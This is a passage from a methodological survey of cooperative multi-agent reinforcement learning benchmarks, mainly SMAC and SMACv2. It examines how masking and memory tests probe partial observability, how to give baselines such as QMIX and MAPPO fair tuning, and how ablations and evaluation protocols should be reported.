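The table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the average value estimate. The last column shows how much larger the error was than it was for a network that had every feature.

| Scenario | Error with everything hidden | Increase due to hiding |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC 3s_vs_5z | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| SMAC 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| SMAC 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 5.4 |
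| SMAC corridor | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| SMAC 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| SMAC 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 7 |
| SMAC 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 7.3 |
| SMACv2 Protoss, 5 against 5 | 17.9 | 11.9 |
| SMACv2 Terran, 5 against 5 | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| SMACv2 Zerg, 5 against 5 | 33 | 17.6 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because some values are hard to predict even with full information. On 5m_vs_6m, the error was 14 per cent with nothing hidden. Hiding everything added at most about 7 points on SMAC and at least 12 on SMACv2, so SMACv2 battles differ more from one another in ways that affect their value.

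The low errors alone don't support Ellis and colleagues' further conclusion that SMAC doesn't require complex closed-loop policies. Suppose one of two enemies, chosen at random, starts each battle wounded, and the team wins only if it attacks that one first. A trained team that always identifies the wounded enemy and attacks it first has the same value in every battle, so a network given no observations could predict that value perfectly. But a team that couldn't see which enemy was wounded would lose half its battles.

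Two of the SMAC results may be real cases of this. On corridor, the value estimates were predictable to within 8 per cent, yet no open-loop policy learned to win. The lowest error is on 3s_vs_5z, the kiting scenario, where Samvelyan and colleagues had found memory crucial. A team that kites reliably will have similar battles, but it may need a lot of information to kite that well. A large masking error is therefore good evidence that battles vary, but concluding from a small one that agents don't need the masked information also requires training agents without it.

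The test is more useful for comparing features. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding the enemies' health added 3.7 points to the error, while hiding all information about allies added only about 0.2. On the SMACv2 scenarios, hiding the allies added 4 to 5 points and hiding the enemies 5 to 7, so the value estimates there depend on both. Each combination of scenario, trained team and hidden features took about an hour.

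### Information that only a teammate has

An agent may need to observe the battle without needing any information from its teammates. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent observes something that is relevant to another agent's present or future choice, and that the other agent neither knows nor can infer from its own observations. This excludes hidden facts that don't affect the task and facts that nobody on the team can discover.

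By this definition, SMAC hides very little from the agents. They can see further than they can shoot, and the armies start close together. An agent can usually do well by walking towards the enemy and attacking whatever comes into range, without learning what its teammates see.

Ellis and colleagues added the extended partial observability challenge to SMACv2 to create a task that does hide something from the agents. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it. Every other agent then gets one random draw, and with probability $1 - p$ it cannot see that enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. If the agent that first spotted the enemy dies, the next one to come within range takes over its role, and the others draw again. At the recommended setting, $p = 0$, only one agent at a time can see each enemy. The agents cannot send messages, so they have to pass on information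 through their behaviour.

Setting $p$ to 1 serves as a control because it restores normal sight and leaves the rest of the battle unchanged. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the scenarios with $p = 1$, but struggled to reach even modest win rates with $p = 0$. The scenarios were nearly as hard with $p = 0.5$ as with $p = 0$. QMIX's performance generally fell less than MAPPO's, but with three training runs each, this is weak evidence that QMIX handles hidden information better.

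Missing information may explain only part of the gap. Ellis and colleagues describe $p = 0$ as a setting in which only the first agent to see an enemy can target it. If the others really can't attack that enemy, the team loses firepower as well as information, and even perfect communication wouldn't restore its win rate. Researchers could test this by letting the agents pool their observations while keeping the attack restrictions.

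Ellis and colleagues also had to adjust the task before the gap became clear. With SMAC's mask of available actions in place, $p$ made little difference, so they removed the mask. They gave the team six units against five because, in an even battle, the agents seemed too busy with basic fighting for the choice of target to matter much. The challenge therefore shows that private information can be made important in these battles, but not that it matters much in ordinary SMACv2.

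### Agents without observations

Agents can also score highly by following a convention. Tessera and colleagues built the Prediction Game to study this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. At every step, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The team's reward increases with the number of correct predictions.

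Tessera and colleagues trained four kinds of agent with IPPO, ten times each. The agents were either recurrent, with a network that carries a memory from step to step, or memoryless, and each type had a "blind" version that received no observations, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents in the team with partners that followed a fixed rule.

| Agents | Score when trained together | Score with two partners replaced |
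|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can score about 9 because agents are easiest to predict when they keep to a fixed pattern of actions. If one agent favours an action, its teammates earn more by predicting it, and the whole team then gains if the agent chooses it even more often. In the recorded actions, the blind agents settled on fixed patterns of this kind. The agents that could see did much the same, and their actions had little statistical connection with their observations or memory.

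With unfamiliar partners, the recurrent agents did no better than the blind ones, within the margin of error, even though the recurrent agents could see some of what was happening. This comparison between rows is more informative than the fall from about 9 to under 5, which isn't an exact measure of the effect of a broken convention. The new partners started each episode at a random point in a cycle, so nobody could have predicted their first moves reliably.

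Tessera and colleagues then trained agents from scratch with two fixed partners. Each partner repeats an action for a set number of steps before moving to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. This time the recurrent agents learned to predict well, the memoryless agents did worse, and the blind agents failed.

In the example sequence, an agent that sees its partner play 2 and remembers nothing can't tell whether the next action will be 2 or 3. Its best guess is 2, which is right two times out of three. An agent with a memory can tell by counting the repeats. A blind agent doesn't know where in the cycle its partner began.

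So the recurrent agents in the earlier experiment could use their observations, but training with cooperative partners had never made it worthwhile. As in the original Overcooked, they had encountered only the situations their own behavior produced.

The Prediction Game favours conventions unusually strongly because it rewards predictability directly. A blind agent would do much worse in most battles. The result shows that an agent can get a nearly perfect score while ignoring every observation, but finding out how often this happens elsewhere requires testing each benchmark separately.

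### An audit of 37 scenarios

The same group carried out a much larger test in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. The audit covered 37 scenarios from MPE, SMAX, MaBrax, Hanabi and two versions of Overcooked. It trained recurrent and memoryless versions of IPPO and MAPPO ten times each, with settings tuned for each scenario. (Agents in the original Overcooked see everything, so MAPPO's extra information would be redundant, and the audit used only IPPO there.)

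The central comparison is the memory-reactive gap:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{recurrent}}) - J(\pi_{\text{memoryless}})$$

Each difference is between two training runs with the same algorithm, scenario and seed. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the median difference is above zero. It ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that favour the recurrent policy. If the recurrent policy had no real advantage, the probability that all of ten differences would favour it would be 1 in 1,024. Pairing runs by seed probably adds little precision but does no harm.

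A scenario counts as one where memory helps only if the gap is significant and the recurrent policy's actions also depend on its memory. To check the second condition, the audit uses a quantity from information theory called mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It applies the idea in five ways:

- *Observation use* is how well an agent's current observation predicts its action.
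- *History use* is how much its past adds to that prediction.
- *Private-information flow* is how much a teammate's record of what it has seen and done adds to the agent's own record.
- *Synchronous coupling* is how far two agents' simultaneous actions go together, beyond what their current observations explain.
- *Temporal influence* is how much a teammate's past adds to the agent's own past in predicting its next action.

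For private-information flow from agent $i$ to agent $j$, the formula is

$$\text{PIF}_{i \to j} = \frac{I(h_i ; a_j \mid h_j)}{\mathbb{H}(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about $j$'s action $a_j$ given its history $h_j$, which includes its current observation. The numerator is the part of that uncertainty that is removed by also knowing $i$'s history, so the ratio runs from 0 to 1.

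These estimates are rarely exactly zero, even when the quantities are unrelated. The audit therefore shuffles each agent's actions within an episode and recalculates the measure. A property counts as present if the original value is higher than the average shuffled value for at least one agent under at least one version of the algorithms. The table shows how many scenarios passed.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information | Synchronous coupling | Temporal influence |
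|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original scenarios | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory raised scores in 16 of the 37 scenarios, 15 of them in MPE and SMAX. A new memory mechanism tested only on MaBrax and Overcooked would have little chance of showing any benefit. MPE, the simplest suite in the audit, is the only one in which every scenario passed every test.

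Memory may still help in a scenario that fails the memory test, because recurrent networks can be harder to train. In the original Overcooked, where memory is of little use, the recurrent policy's median return on one layout was 220 lower than the memoryless policy's. On MaBrax's four-legged "ant" it was about 1,000 lower. A training disadvantage of that size could hide a real but modest benefit from memory.

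In Hanabi, recurrent policies scored only 0.28 points more than memoryless ones (out of 25), which was not a significant difference. One possible reason is that the agents' observations include the whole discard pile, so they don't have to remember which cards have gone. Tessera and colleagues (2025) noted that different observations might make memory necessary. The 2026 audit instead attributes the result to IPPO and MAPPO failing to make good use of recurrent networks. We can't tell from the score gap alone which explanation is right.

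### A clock without eyes, and eyes without a clock

The SMAX results seem to conflict with the open-loop experiments on SMAC. In the audit, memory helped in every SMAX scenario, most of all in 2s3z. But on SMAC's 2s3z, MAPPO did just as well with only the time step and the agent's identity, so it seems odd that agents would need to remember past observations in the SMAX version.

SMAX doesn't use the StarCraft engine, so a scenario with the same name and units as one in SMAC need not have the same solution. For example, a fixed plan can win 2s3z in SMAC, but that doesn't mean one can in SMAX.

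The two controls also take away different things.

| Agent | Current observation | Sense of time | Memory of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | No | Yes | No |
| Memoryless | Yes | Only if the observation reveals it | No |
| Blind and memoryless | No | No | No |
| Blind and recurrent | No | Can count steps | No |
| Recurrent | Yes | Can count steps | Yes |

Both results could therefore be true of a single scenario. Suppose an agent wins only if it waits for two steps and attacks on the third, and its observations don't change while it waits. An open-loop agent wins every time, and so does a recurrent agent, by counting. A memoryless agent can't tell the first step from the third, so it can only attack with the same probability $q$ at each step. It wins with probability $(1-q)^2 q$, which is at most about 15 per cent (when $q = 1/3$). The memory-reactive gap would be large, although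 the agent only has to remember how long it has waited.

Adding the time step to the memoryless agent's observations would separate the two uses of memory. If the gap disappeared, the recurrent network had mainly been using its memory to track time. If the gap remained, the agents probably needed to remember something they had seen, such as an enemy that had moved out of range.

### How far to trust the information measures

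Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learn, not the scenarios themselves, so a stronger algorithm might produce a different profile. They add that the estimates are biased when samples are limited, and that borderline cases should be interpreted cautiously.

The problem with private-information flow is not limited to borderline cases, because its exact value is zero for every team in the audit. Each agent chooses its action from its own history, $\pi_j(a_j \mid h_j)$. Given that history, the only uncertainty left is the agent's own random draw, which its teammate's information cannot help predict.

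The positive values must therefore come from estimation error. The audit compares each situation with others that are similar but not identical, so it captures the agent's own history only roughly, and a teammate's record can supply details that the estimate has lost. The same error affects history use, which should be exactly zero for a memoryless policy. On one Overcooked layout, the audit estimated history use at 0.17 for the memoryless policy and 0.09 for the recurrent one.

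Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history, leaving no lost detail for the teammate's record to fill in. A better baseline would keep each agent's history and draw a fresh action from its trained policy. Any private-information flow measured in that data would have to be estimation error.

A teammate's information helped predict actions in 26 scenarios, but this is therefore weak evidence that agents in those scenarios needed it. A negative result can mislead too. Hanabi failed this test, although the game consists largely of giving a partner hints about cards they can't see.

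The measure does seem to depend on what agents can see. It was positive in one of five original Overcooked layouts and nine of 11 in OvercookedV2, which hides information from teammates by design. Part of that difference may be because four versions of the algorithms could pass the test in OvercookedV2, compared with two in the original. But the values were also larger on the six layouts that are new in OvercookedV2, where the highest value for each layout ranged from 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 in the original game.

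SMAX shows no such difference, with two-thirds of scenarios positive in both the original and the SMACv2 style. The audit suggests the redesign may not have increased the flow of private information as intended, but with only three SMACv2-style scenarios, it could hardly have detected an increase. Ellis and colleagues also built the extended challenge to make private information matter, rather than relying on random teams and starts, and the audit didn't include that challenge.

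Temporal influence is better justified because it leaves out the agent's current observation, through which a teammate's earlier actions can have a real effect. It was higher in MPE's speaker-listener task than in the other two MPE tasks. In speaker-listener, one agent sees the goal and has to guide another through a narrow message channel. But influence isn't necessarily cooperation, since an agent that blocks its teammate's path also influences what the teammate does next.

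A more direct check is to change what the agents observe and measure the change in score. Tessera and colleagues added random noise to the observations of memoryless agents in two MPE tasks. As expected, scores fell further in the task where observation use was higher. The experiment shows that these agents depended on their observations, but two tasks are too few to establish a general relationship between observation use and the drop in score.

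### Matching the control to the claim

Single-agent research has a simpler test for whether hidden information matters. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents do better when they have more information about the state, with everything else roughly equal. The same idea works for teams, where a researcher could train a third set of agents that receive all their teammates' observations during execution and compare them with the recurrent and memoryless agents.

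If the fully informed agents do much better than the other two, the hidden information is valuable but the recurrent agents haven't learned to recover it. That may be impossible, in which case no algorithm that acts on local observations could close the gap. If all three do equally well, the scenario is a poor test of partial observability, at least for that algorithm. This comparison would help to explain the Hanabi result, which comparing only recurrent and reactive agents doesn't settle.

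Researchers can use controls of this kind to test what a scenario requires of the agents. To explain why one algorithm beats another, they have to run the control on both algorithms. The win rates below are invented.

| Algorithm | With memory | Without memory | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 5 |
| B | 75 | 55 | 20 |

A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's with memory and 25 points higher without it, so its lead must come from something other than better use of memory, such as faster learning or better exploration. B gains more from memory, although A had less room to improve. Because memory helps in this scenario, a paper might wrongly credit A's lead to better use of it.

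Filling the four cells of that table takes twice as many training runs as the usual comparison, and each version needs its own tuning. A memoryless agent trained with settings chosen for a recurrent one may do badly for that reason alone, which would make the scenario appear to require memory when it doesn't.

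## Giving the baselines a fair chance

A benchmark score applies to one implementation of an algorithm with one set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Two versions of QMIX can use the same mixing network but differ in their learning rate, how long they explore and how many battles they run at once. If a team tunes its new algorithm for months but runs QMIX with its default settings, the comparison partly measures the extra tuning.

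### Old algorithms with new settings

Several later algorithms loosen QMIX's restriction on how the agents' values combine, and their developers reported beating QMIX on SMAC. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) read the code of these algorithms and found that they differed from QMIX in other ways. For example, QPLEX's mixing network was more than eleven times the size of QMIX's.

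Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX on each scenario separately and left its central idea alone. These are some of the win rates before and after:

| Scenario | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 |
| corridor | 0 | 100 |

They then retrained QMIX and its rivals under matched conditions, with 10 million steps and five training runs each. Over nine SMAC scenarios, QMIX averaged 94.3 per cent, ahead of its successors Qatten (92.7), QPLEX (91.9) and WQMIX (89.8). VDN averaged 90.4. The successors' advantage on SMAC had disappeared, and so had the evidence that QMIX's restriction limited its performance there.

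The results are weaker evidence that QMIX is the best of the five. Most of its lead comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two scenarios used for tuning, where QMIX won 75 per cent of battles and VDN won 43 per cent. On the other eight scenarios, QMIX averaged 96.8 per cent, Qatten 96.5 and VDN 96.4.

Matching the conditions can also put an algorithm at a disadvantage. LICA, which drops the restriction entirely, averaged 24 per cent. But Hu and colleagues had shrunk its value network to about a seventy-sixth of the original size, and LICA's developers had trained it on 64 million steps. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well LICA performs as designed.

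A more recent result is consistent with the QMIX study. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an algorithm designed for tasks that QMIX can't represent, but its win rates on SMACv2 were about the same as QMIX's. The paper attributes this to SMACv2 inheriting SMAC's rewards, which almost satisfy QMIX's restriction. The restriction still matters in other tasks. Hu and colleagues describe a game where the reward is 12 if both agents pick the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX can learn to avoid the first action, which leaves the agents with a reward of 0.

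#### PPO and independent learners

Many researchers believed that PPO needed too much experience to be useful for teams. QMIX is off-policy, so it stores past episodes in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. PPO is on-policy, so it learns from recent episodes and then discards them. Yu and colleagues compared QMIX with two versions of PPO, MAPPO and IPPO, on 23 SMAC scenarios, with six training runs each and up to 10 million steps. MAPPO and IPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most scenarios.

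The old belief was still partly right for shorter training. Yu and colleagues also report results at the smaller step counts used in earlier work on the RODE algorithm. At those step counts, QMIX won 83 per cent of battles on MMM2, while MAPPO won 52 per cent. By the end of the longer runs, MAPPO was slightly ahead, with 91 per cent to QMIX's 88.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues challenged the belief that a team has to learn a joint or centralised value function. They compared IPPO's results with MAPPO results from an anonymous manuscript. IPPO's win rate was 80 per cent on corridor, where MAPPO's was zero, and 60 per cent on 6h_vs_8z, where MAPPO's was 9 per cent. Their own version of IPPO with a central value function also did substantially worse than plain IPPO on several hard scenarios.

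A few months later, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won 100 per cent of battles on corridor. SMAC's global state leaves out each agent's identity and available actions, so they had added the agent's own observation to the input of MAPPO's value function, or critic. Many other details differed between the studies, so this change may not explain the whole jump from 0 to 100 per cent. But it suggests that the programs in the early studies had used central information poorly, and their results didn't show that such information was useless.

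Whether central information helps also depends on the task. In Hanabi, Yu and colleagues found that IPPO and MAPPO both scored about 24 points with two players, but with five players MAPPO scored 23.0 and IPPO 20.8.

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five training runs each, and found a similar pattern in Multi-Robot Warehouse. In the smallest warehouse, MAPPO and IPPO scored about the same with two robots (21.2 and 20.2), but MAPPO scored higher with four (49.4 and 31.8). The researchers suggest that four robots have to coordinate to avoid getting stuck in narrow passages, while two rarely meet there.

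Their study also undermined the general claim that independent learning is inferior. On most foraging tasks, simple independent learners did as well as centralised ones, because going to the nearest food works fairly well and needs little coordination.

In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster and earned higher returns than independent learners in a board game, another case where a central critic helped. But MAPPO no longer leads in the warehouse, where Papadopoulos and colleagues found that HAPPO, a related algorithm, outscored it on both of their four-robot tasks (24.1 to 17.1 and 9.7 to 4.1).

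### Details that have to match

The studies above point to six details that a comparison should either match or report:

- The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the network's weights. QMIX originally used one called RMSProp. Hu and colleagues credit a switch to Adam, another common optimiser, with a 100 per cent rise in win rate on corridor.
- The number of parallel environments is the number of copies of the game that run at once to collect experience.
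- The exploration schedule controls how quickly agents stop acting at random. Stretching it from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised QMIX's win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38 per cent, but at a million steps training collapsed.
- With parameter sharing, all agents use one network. On MMM2, Yu and colleagues' MAPPO won 91 per cent of battles with sharing and 13 per cent without it. Sharing isn't always necessary, since HAPPO did well in the warehouse with separate networks.
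- The networks may be recurrent or feed-forward, meaning without a memory. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave IPPO the last four observations on most scenarios instead of a recurrent memory. Yu and colleagues did the same for MAPPO on 3s_vs_5z but used recurrent networks on most other scenarios.
- The inputs to the central critic matter for QMIX as well as MAPPO. When Yu and colleagues added every agent's observations to the input of QMIX's mixing network, its win rate on 6h_vs_8z rose from 9 to 40 per cent.

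An algorithm's name often doesn't specify these choices. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) makes one of them explicit by calling IPPO with shared networks "IPPO-PS".

*MA-JEPA* (2026) goes further for its QMIX baseline by using Hu and colleagues' improved code and listing the optimiser, the eight parallel environments, the exploration schedule and more than a dozen other settings. Readers can therefore see that exploration falls over 100,000 steps, a fifth of the number Hu and colleagues chose for 6h_vs_8z.

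#### How parallel environments change learning

The number of parallel environments looks like a matter of speed, but it also changes how much an algorithm learns from a given number of steps. Hu and colleagues write the total number of steps as

$$S = E \cdot P \cdot I$$

where $E$ is the number of steps in an episode, $P$ is the number of parallel environments and $I$ is the number of times the policy is updated. Suppose two laboratories each train for 10 million steps on battles of 100 steps. With eight environments, the policy gets 12,500 updates. With 64 environments it gets about 1,560, because each round of play uses up eight times as many steps.

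Two laboratories could both report "10 million steps" even though one updated its policy eight times as often because it ran fewer environments in parallel. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, fewer environments gave better final performance for the same number of steps, but training took longer and was less stable. A laboratory running more environments could compensate by making several updates after each round of data collection, but it would then have to report the number of updates too.

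The details also interact. QMIX had a reputation for learning badly with parallel environments, and Hu and colleagues found that using Adam solved the problem. A researcher who copied the eight environments but kept RMSProp could end up with a weaker QMIX than the original.

### The luck of the best setting

Tuning can make an algorithm look better without improving it. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings for a new method, each with a true win rate of 50 per cent. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The researcher reports the setting with the highest measured win rate.

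The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.539 on average, so the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{k} X_k\right] = 50 + 5 \times 1.539 \approx 57.7$$

A baseline that also has a true win rate of 50 per cent, run once, will score 50 per cent on average, so the new method seems to be nearly 8 points better. The new method will score higher in 10 of 11 such comparisons, because all eleven measurements come from the same distribution, so the baseline's is equally likely to hold any rank.

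Trying more settings makes this worse: the best of 40 would appear to score about 60.8 per cent. Averaging several training runs for each setting helps. If 5 points is the error of a single run, four runs per setting would bring the best of ten down to 53.8 per cent.

The reliable fix is to train the chosen setting again from new seeds and report only those runs. The setting won because its error happened to be large and positive, but the error in a fresh run doesn't depend on that. If $k^*$ is the chosen setting and $\varepsilon'$ is the new error,

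$$\mathbb{E}\left[X'_{k^*}\right] = 50 + \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon'\right] = 50$$

Fresh runs remove the luck, but they don't make up for tuning only one of the algorithms. If the true win rates of different settings are normally distributed around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured win rates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2$ points. On average, 80 per cent of the winning setting's measured lead over 50 per cent is then real ($10^2/(10^2 + 5^2)$).

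| True win rates of the ten settings | Best measurement | Fresh runs of that setting | Baseline with one arbitrary setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 57.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Vary around 50 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 50.0 |

In the second row, the new method still leads by nearly 14 points in fresh runs. Anyone could reproduce this lead, but it comes entirely from the search. A baseline given the same range of settings and the same search would also reach 63.8.

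Hu and colleagues report that QMIX improved from 84 to 90 per cent on 5m_vs_6m after tuning, and from 0 to 100 per cent on corridor. Picking the best of many noisy results could easily explain the first gain, but not the second.

### Equal budgets

#### Tuning trials

Giving every algorithm the same number of tuning trials is the most direct way to prevent this. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) allows 40 trials for each algorithm. *Certifying cooperation* allows 75 for each of five algorithms in each of three environment configurations, with four training runs per trial, for a total of 4,500 runs. These runs are shorter than the final ones to save time, which could favour settings that learn quickly at first, but according to the paper, scores had largely levelled off by then.

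*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, tries 140 random settings for most combinations of algorithm and task. It selects the best setting using a separate group of teammates and plots the returns from all the settings. This plot helps readers choose an algorithm, because one that works with most settings may be a better choice than one with a slightly higher best return.

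Tuning two algorithms with the same number of trials can still be unfair if the search leaves out an important setting. Yu and colleagues report tuning QMIX and MAPPO with grids of equivalent size, although the ranges they list for SMAC give 1,728 combinations for MAPPO and far fewer for QMIX. More importantly, they fixed QMIX's exploration schedule at 50,000 steps. On 6h_vs_8z their QMIX won 9 per cent of battles, while Hu and colleagues, who used a schedule ten times as long and changed several other settings, got 84 per cent. MAPPO's 79-point lead on that scenario is therefore poor evidence of how the two algorithms compare.

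Two algorithms can't always share a search grid, because they may have different hyperparameters. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) searched one grid for IPPO, MAPPO and a related algorithm, with five runs per setting, but needed another grid for a method based on VDN, with only three runs per setting. With fewer runs, the search is more likely to pick a setting that scored well by chance.

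Some researchers give every method the same settings. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) does this and lists any exceptions. Using the same settings makes it easier to isolate the effect of a new idea, but it is fair only if they suit the baselines as well as the new method. They may not, because researchers usually choose them while developing the new method.

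Jo and colleagues kept the original settings for the hyperparameters that S2Q shares with its baselines and searched only over the ones S2Q adds. This is common and takes little compute, but it gives S2Q a search on the benchmark that QMIX doesn't get. Their QMIX averaged 44 per cent on six hard scenarios, while Hu and colleagues' QMIX averaged about 92 per cent on the same six ("Reporting and reproducing results" covers why published QMIX scores differ so much). This difference suggests that S2Q's 29-point lead could shrink a great deal against a well-tuned QMIX, but it doesn't show that QMIX would win, because the training conditions may not be comparable.

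A researcher who can't run a full search over settings can at least check whether a surprisingly weak baseline is badly tuned. In *CooT* (2025), the HSP-meta method did poorly in Overcooked, so the researchers trained seven versions of it with different settings on one kitchen layout and tested the best version on all five layouts. Results improved on only two. A much better setting may still exist, but this check makes it less likely that HSP-meta did poorly because of an unlucky original setting.

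Trial budgets don't include the tuning done during development. An algorithm's inventor will have run it hundreds of times before the official search begins, and will have chosen its search ranges with those runs in mind. Established baselines also have an advantage if the researcher uses the good settings that other people have spent years finding for them.

#### Steps and hours

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave all algorithms the same number of training steps. Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many as off-policy ones: 20 million against 2 million on MPE and Level-Based Foraging, and 40 million against 4 million on SMAC and Multi-Robot Warehouse.

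They argue that off-policy algorithms learn more from each step by reusing old experience, but that on-policy algorithms aren't generally slower to train if the simulator is fast. In a simulator, steps are easy to generate, and researchers mostly wait for computation. Stopping MAPPO at 2 million steps would then penalise it for needing more of them.

One objection to the convention is that steps can be slow to collect outside simulation. On real robots, 20 million steps could take months, and learning from little experience is the main reason to choose an off-policy algorithm. The factor of ten is also arbitrary. If an off-policy algorithm is still improving at 2 million steps, stopping there leaves its final performance unknown.

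Training times give a rough idea of how generous the factor of ten is. In five of the six groups of tasks that Papadopoulos and colleagues timed, QMIX took three to five times as long as MAPPO for the same number of steps. On foraging, 10 million steps took about eight hours for QMIX and two for MAPPO. If time grows in proportion to steps, 2 million steps of QMIX would take about 1.6 hours and 20 million steps of MAPPO about four, so the convention would give MAPPO ten times the experience and two and a half times the computing time.

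The exception was the group of games with image observations, where MAPPO took about twice as long as QMIX, so ten times as many steps would take about twenty times as many hours. Hours also depend on the hardware and the code, so a budget in hours is fair only if every algorithm runs on the same machine with similarly efficient code.

The extra steps don't explain every win for on-policy methods. In Papoudakis and colleagues' warehouse tasks, QMIX learned almost nothing in 4 million steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave it 40 million, the same as MAPPO, on harder versions of the tasks, and it still delivered almost nothing. But QPLEX, another off-policy algorithm, averaged 11.7 on one of those harder tasks, so off-policy methods can learn at least that one.

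Researchers can avoid relying on a single budget by reporting scores at several points in training, against both steps and hours. On MMM2, for example, QMIX is the better choice if training has to stop early, but MAPPO is at least as good if training can continue.

### What an ablation can establish

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of an algorithm, then retrain the algorithm with everything else unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one to find out why IPPO did so much better than earlier independent learners. Without any clipping (PPO's limit on each update), IPPO performed poorly on all six scenarios they tested.

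Clipping may have helped in the ablation only because it makes updates smaller, in which case a lower learning rate might work just as well. They tested this by lowering the learning rate of the version without clipping, and it didn't catch up. Together, the two experiments are much stronger evidence for clipping than the ablation alone, because they rule out this alternative explanation.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test of QMIX's restriction. QMIX relies on the restriction to let agents choose their best actions separately, so it is hard to remove without breaking the algorithm. Hu and colleagues therefore built RIIT, which uses a QMIX-style network only to train separate policies, and removed the single operation that keeps the network's weights from going negative. RIIT did significantly worse without it. This is better evidence that the restriction helps on SMAC than comparing QMIX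 with its successors, which differ from it in many ways at once.

*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its new algorithms on SMACv2 using the baselines' code and settings, changing only the mixing network. The settings were originally tuned for the baselines, so any bias from tuning probably favors them.

An ablation shows what a component contributes to one version of the program, and its contribution may differ in another version. The win rates below are invented, but the pattern is like the one Hu and colleagues describe for Adam and parallel environments.

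| Optimiser | One environment | Eight environments |
|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 60 | 40 |
| Adam | 62 | 85 |

Removing Adam from the best version lowers performance by 45 points, but adding it to the original version raises performance by only 2. Removing the parallel environments lowers performance by 23 points. The two losses add up to 68 points, although the best version is only 25 points better than the original. A paper that reported only the losses would make each component look more valuable than it is.

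Like memoryless agents, the reduced version needs its own tuning. Otherwise, some of the drop in performance may come from settings that no longer suit it.

To find out whether a new idea explains an algorithm's lead, a researcher can remove only that idea and compare the result with the baseline. Suppose the full algorithm wins 82 per cent of battles, the version without the new idea wins 80, and the published baseline wins 60. The idea then accounts for 2 points of the 22-point lead, and differences in code and tuning account for the other 20.

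## Measuring performance and uncertainty

Scores vary between training runs of the same algorithm and between battles played by the same trained team. Researchers therefore have to decide how many times to train the algorithm, how many battles to play and how to combine the results. Gorsane and colleagues proposed standard choices for cooperative MARL. They took most of their statistical tools from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which studied single-agent benchmarks such as Atari games.

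### The standard protocol

The procedure is the same for every algorithm and scenario:

1. Train the algorithm ten times, from ten random seeds.
2. Every 10,000 training steps, play 32 evaluation episodes with the current policy. Record the mean return and the benchmark's own measure, such as win rate, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.
3. After training, play 320 episodes with the best joint policy found along the way.
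4. Rescale the mean return of those 320 episodes to lie between 0 and 1. If $G$ is the return, and $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns of any algorithm on that scenario, the normalised score is

$$x = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

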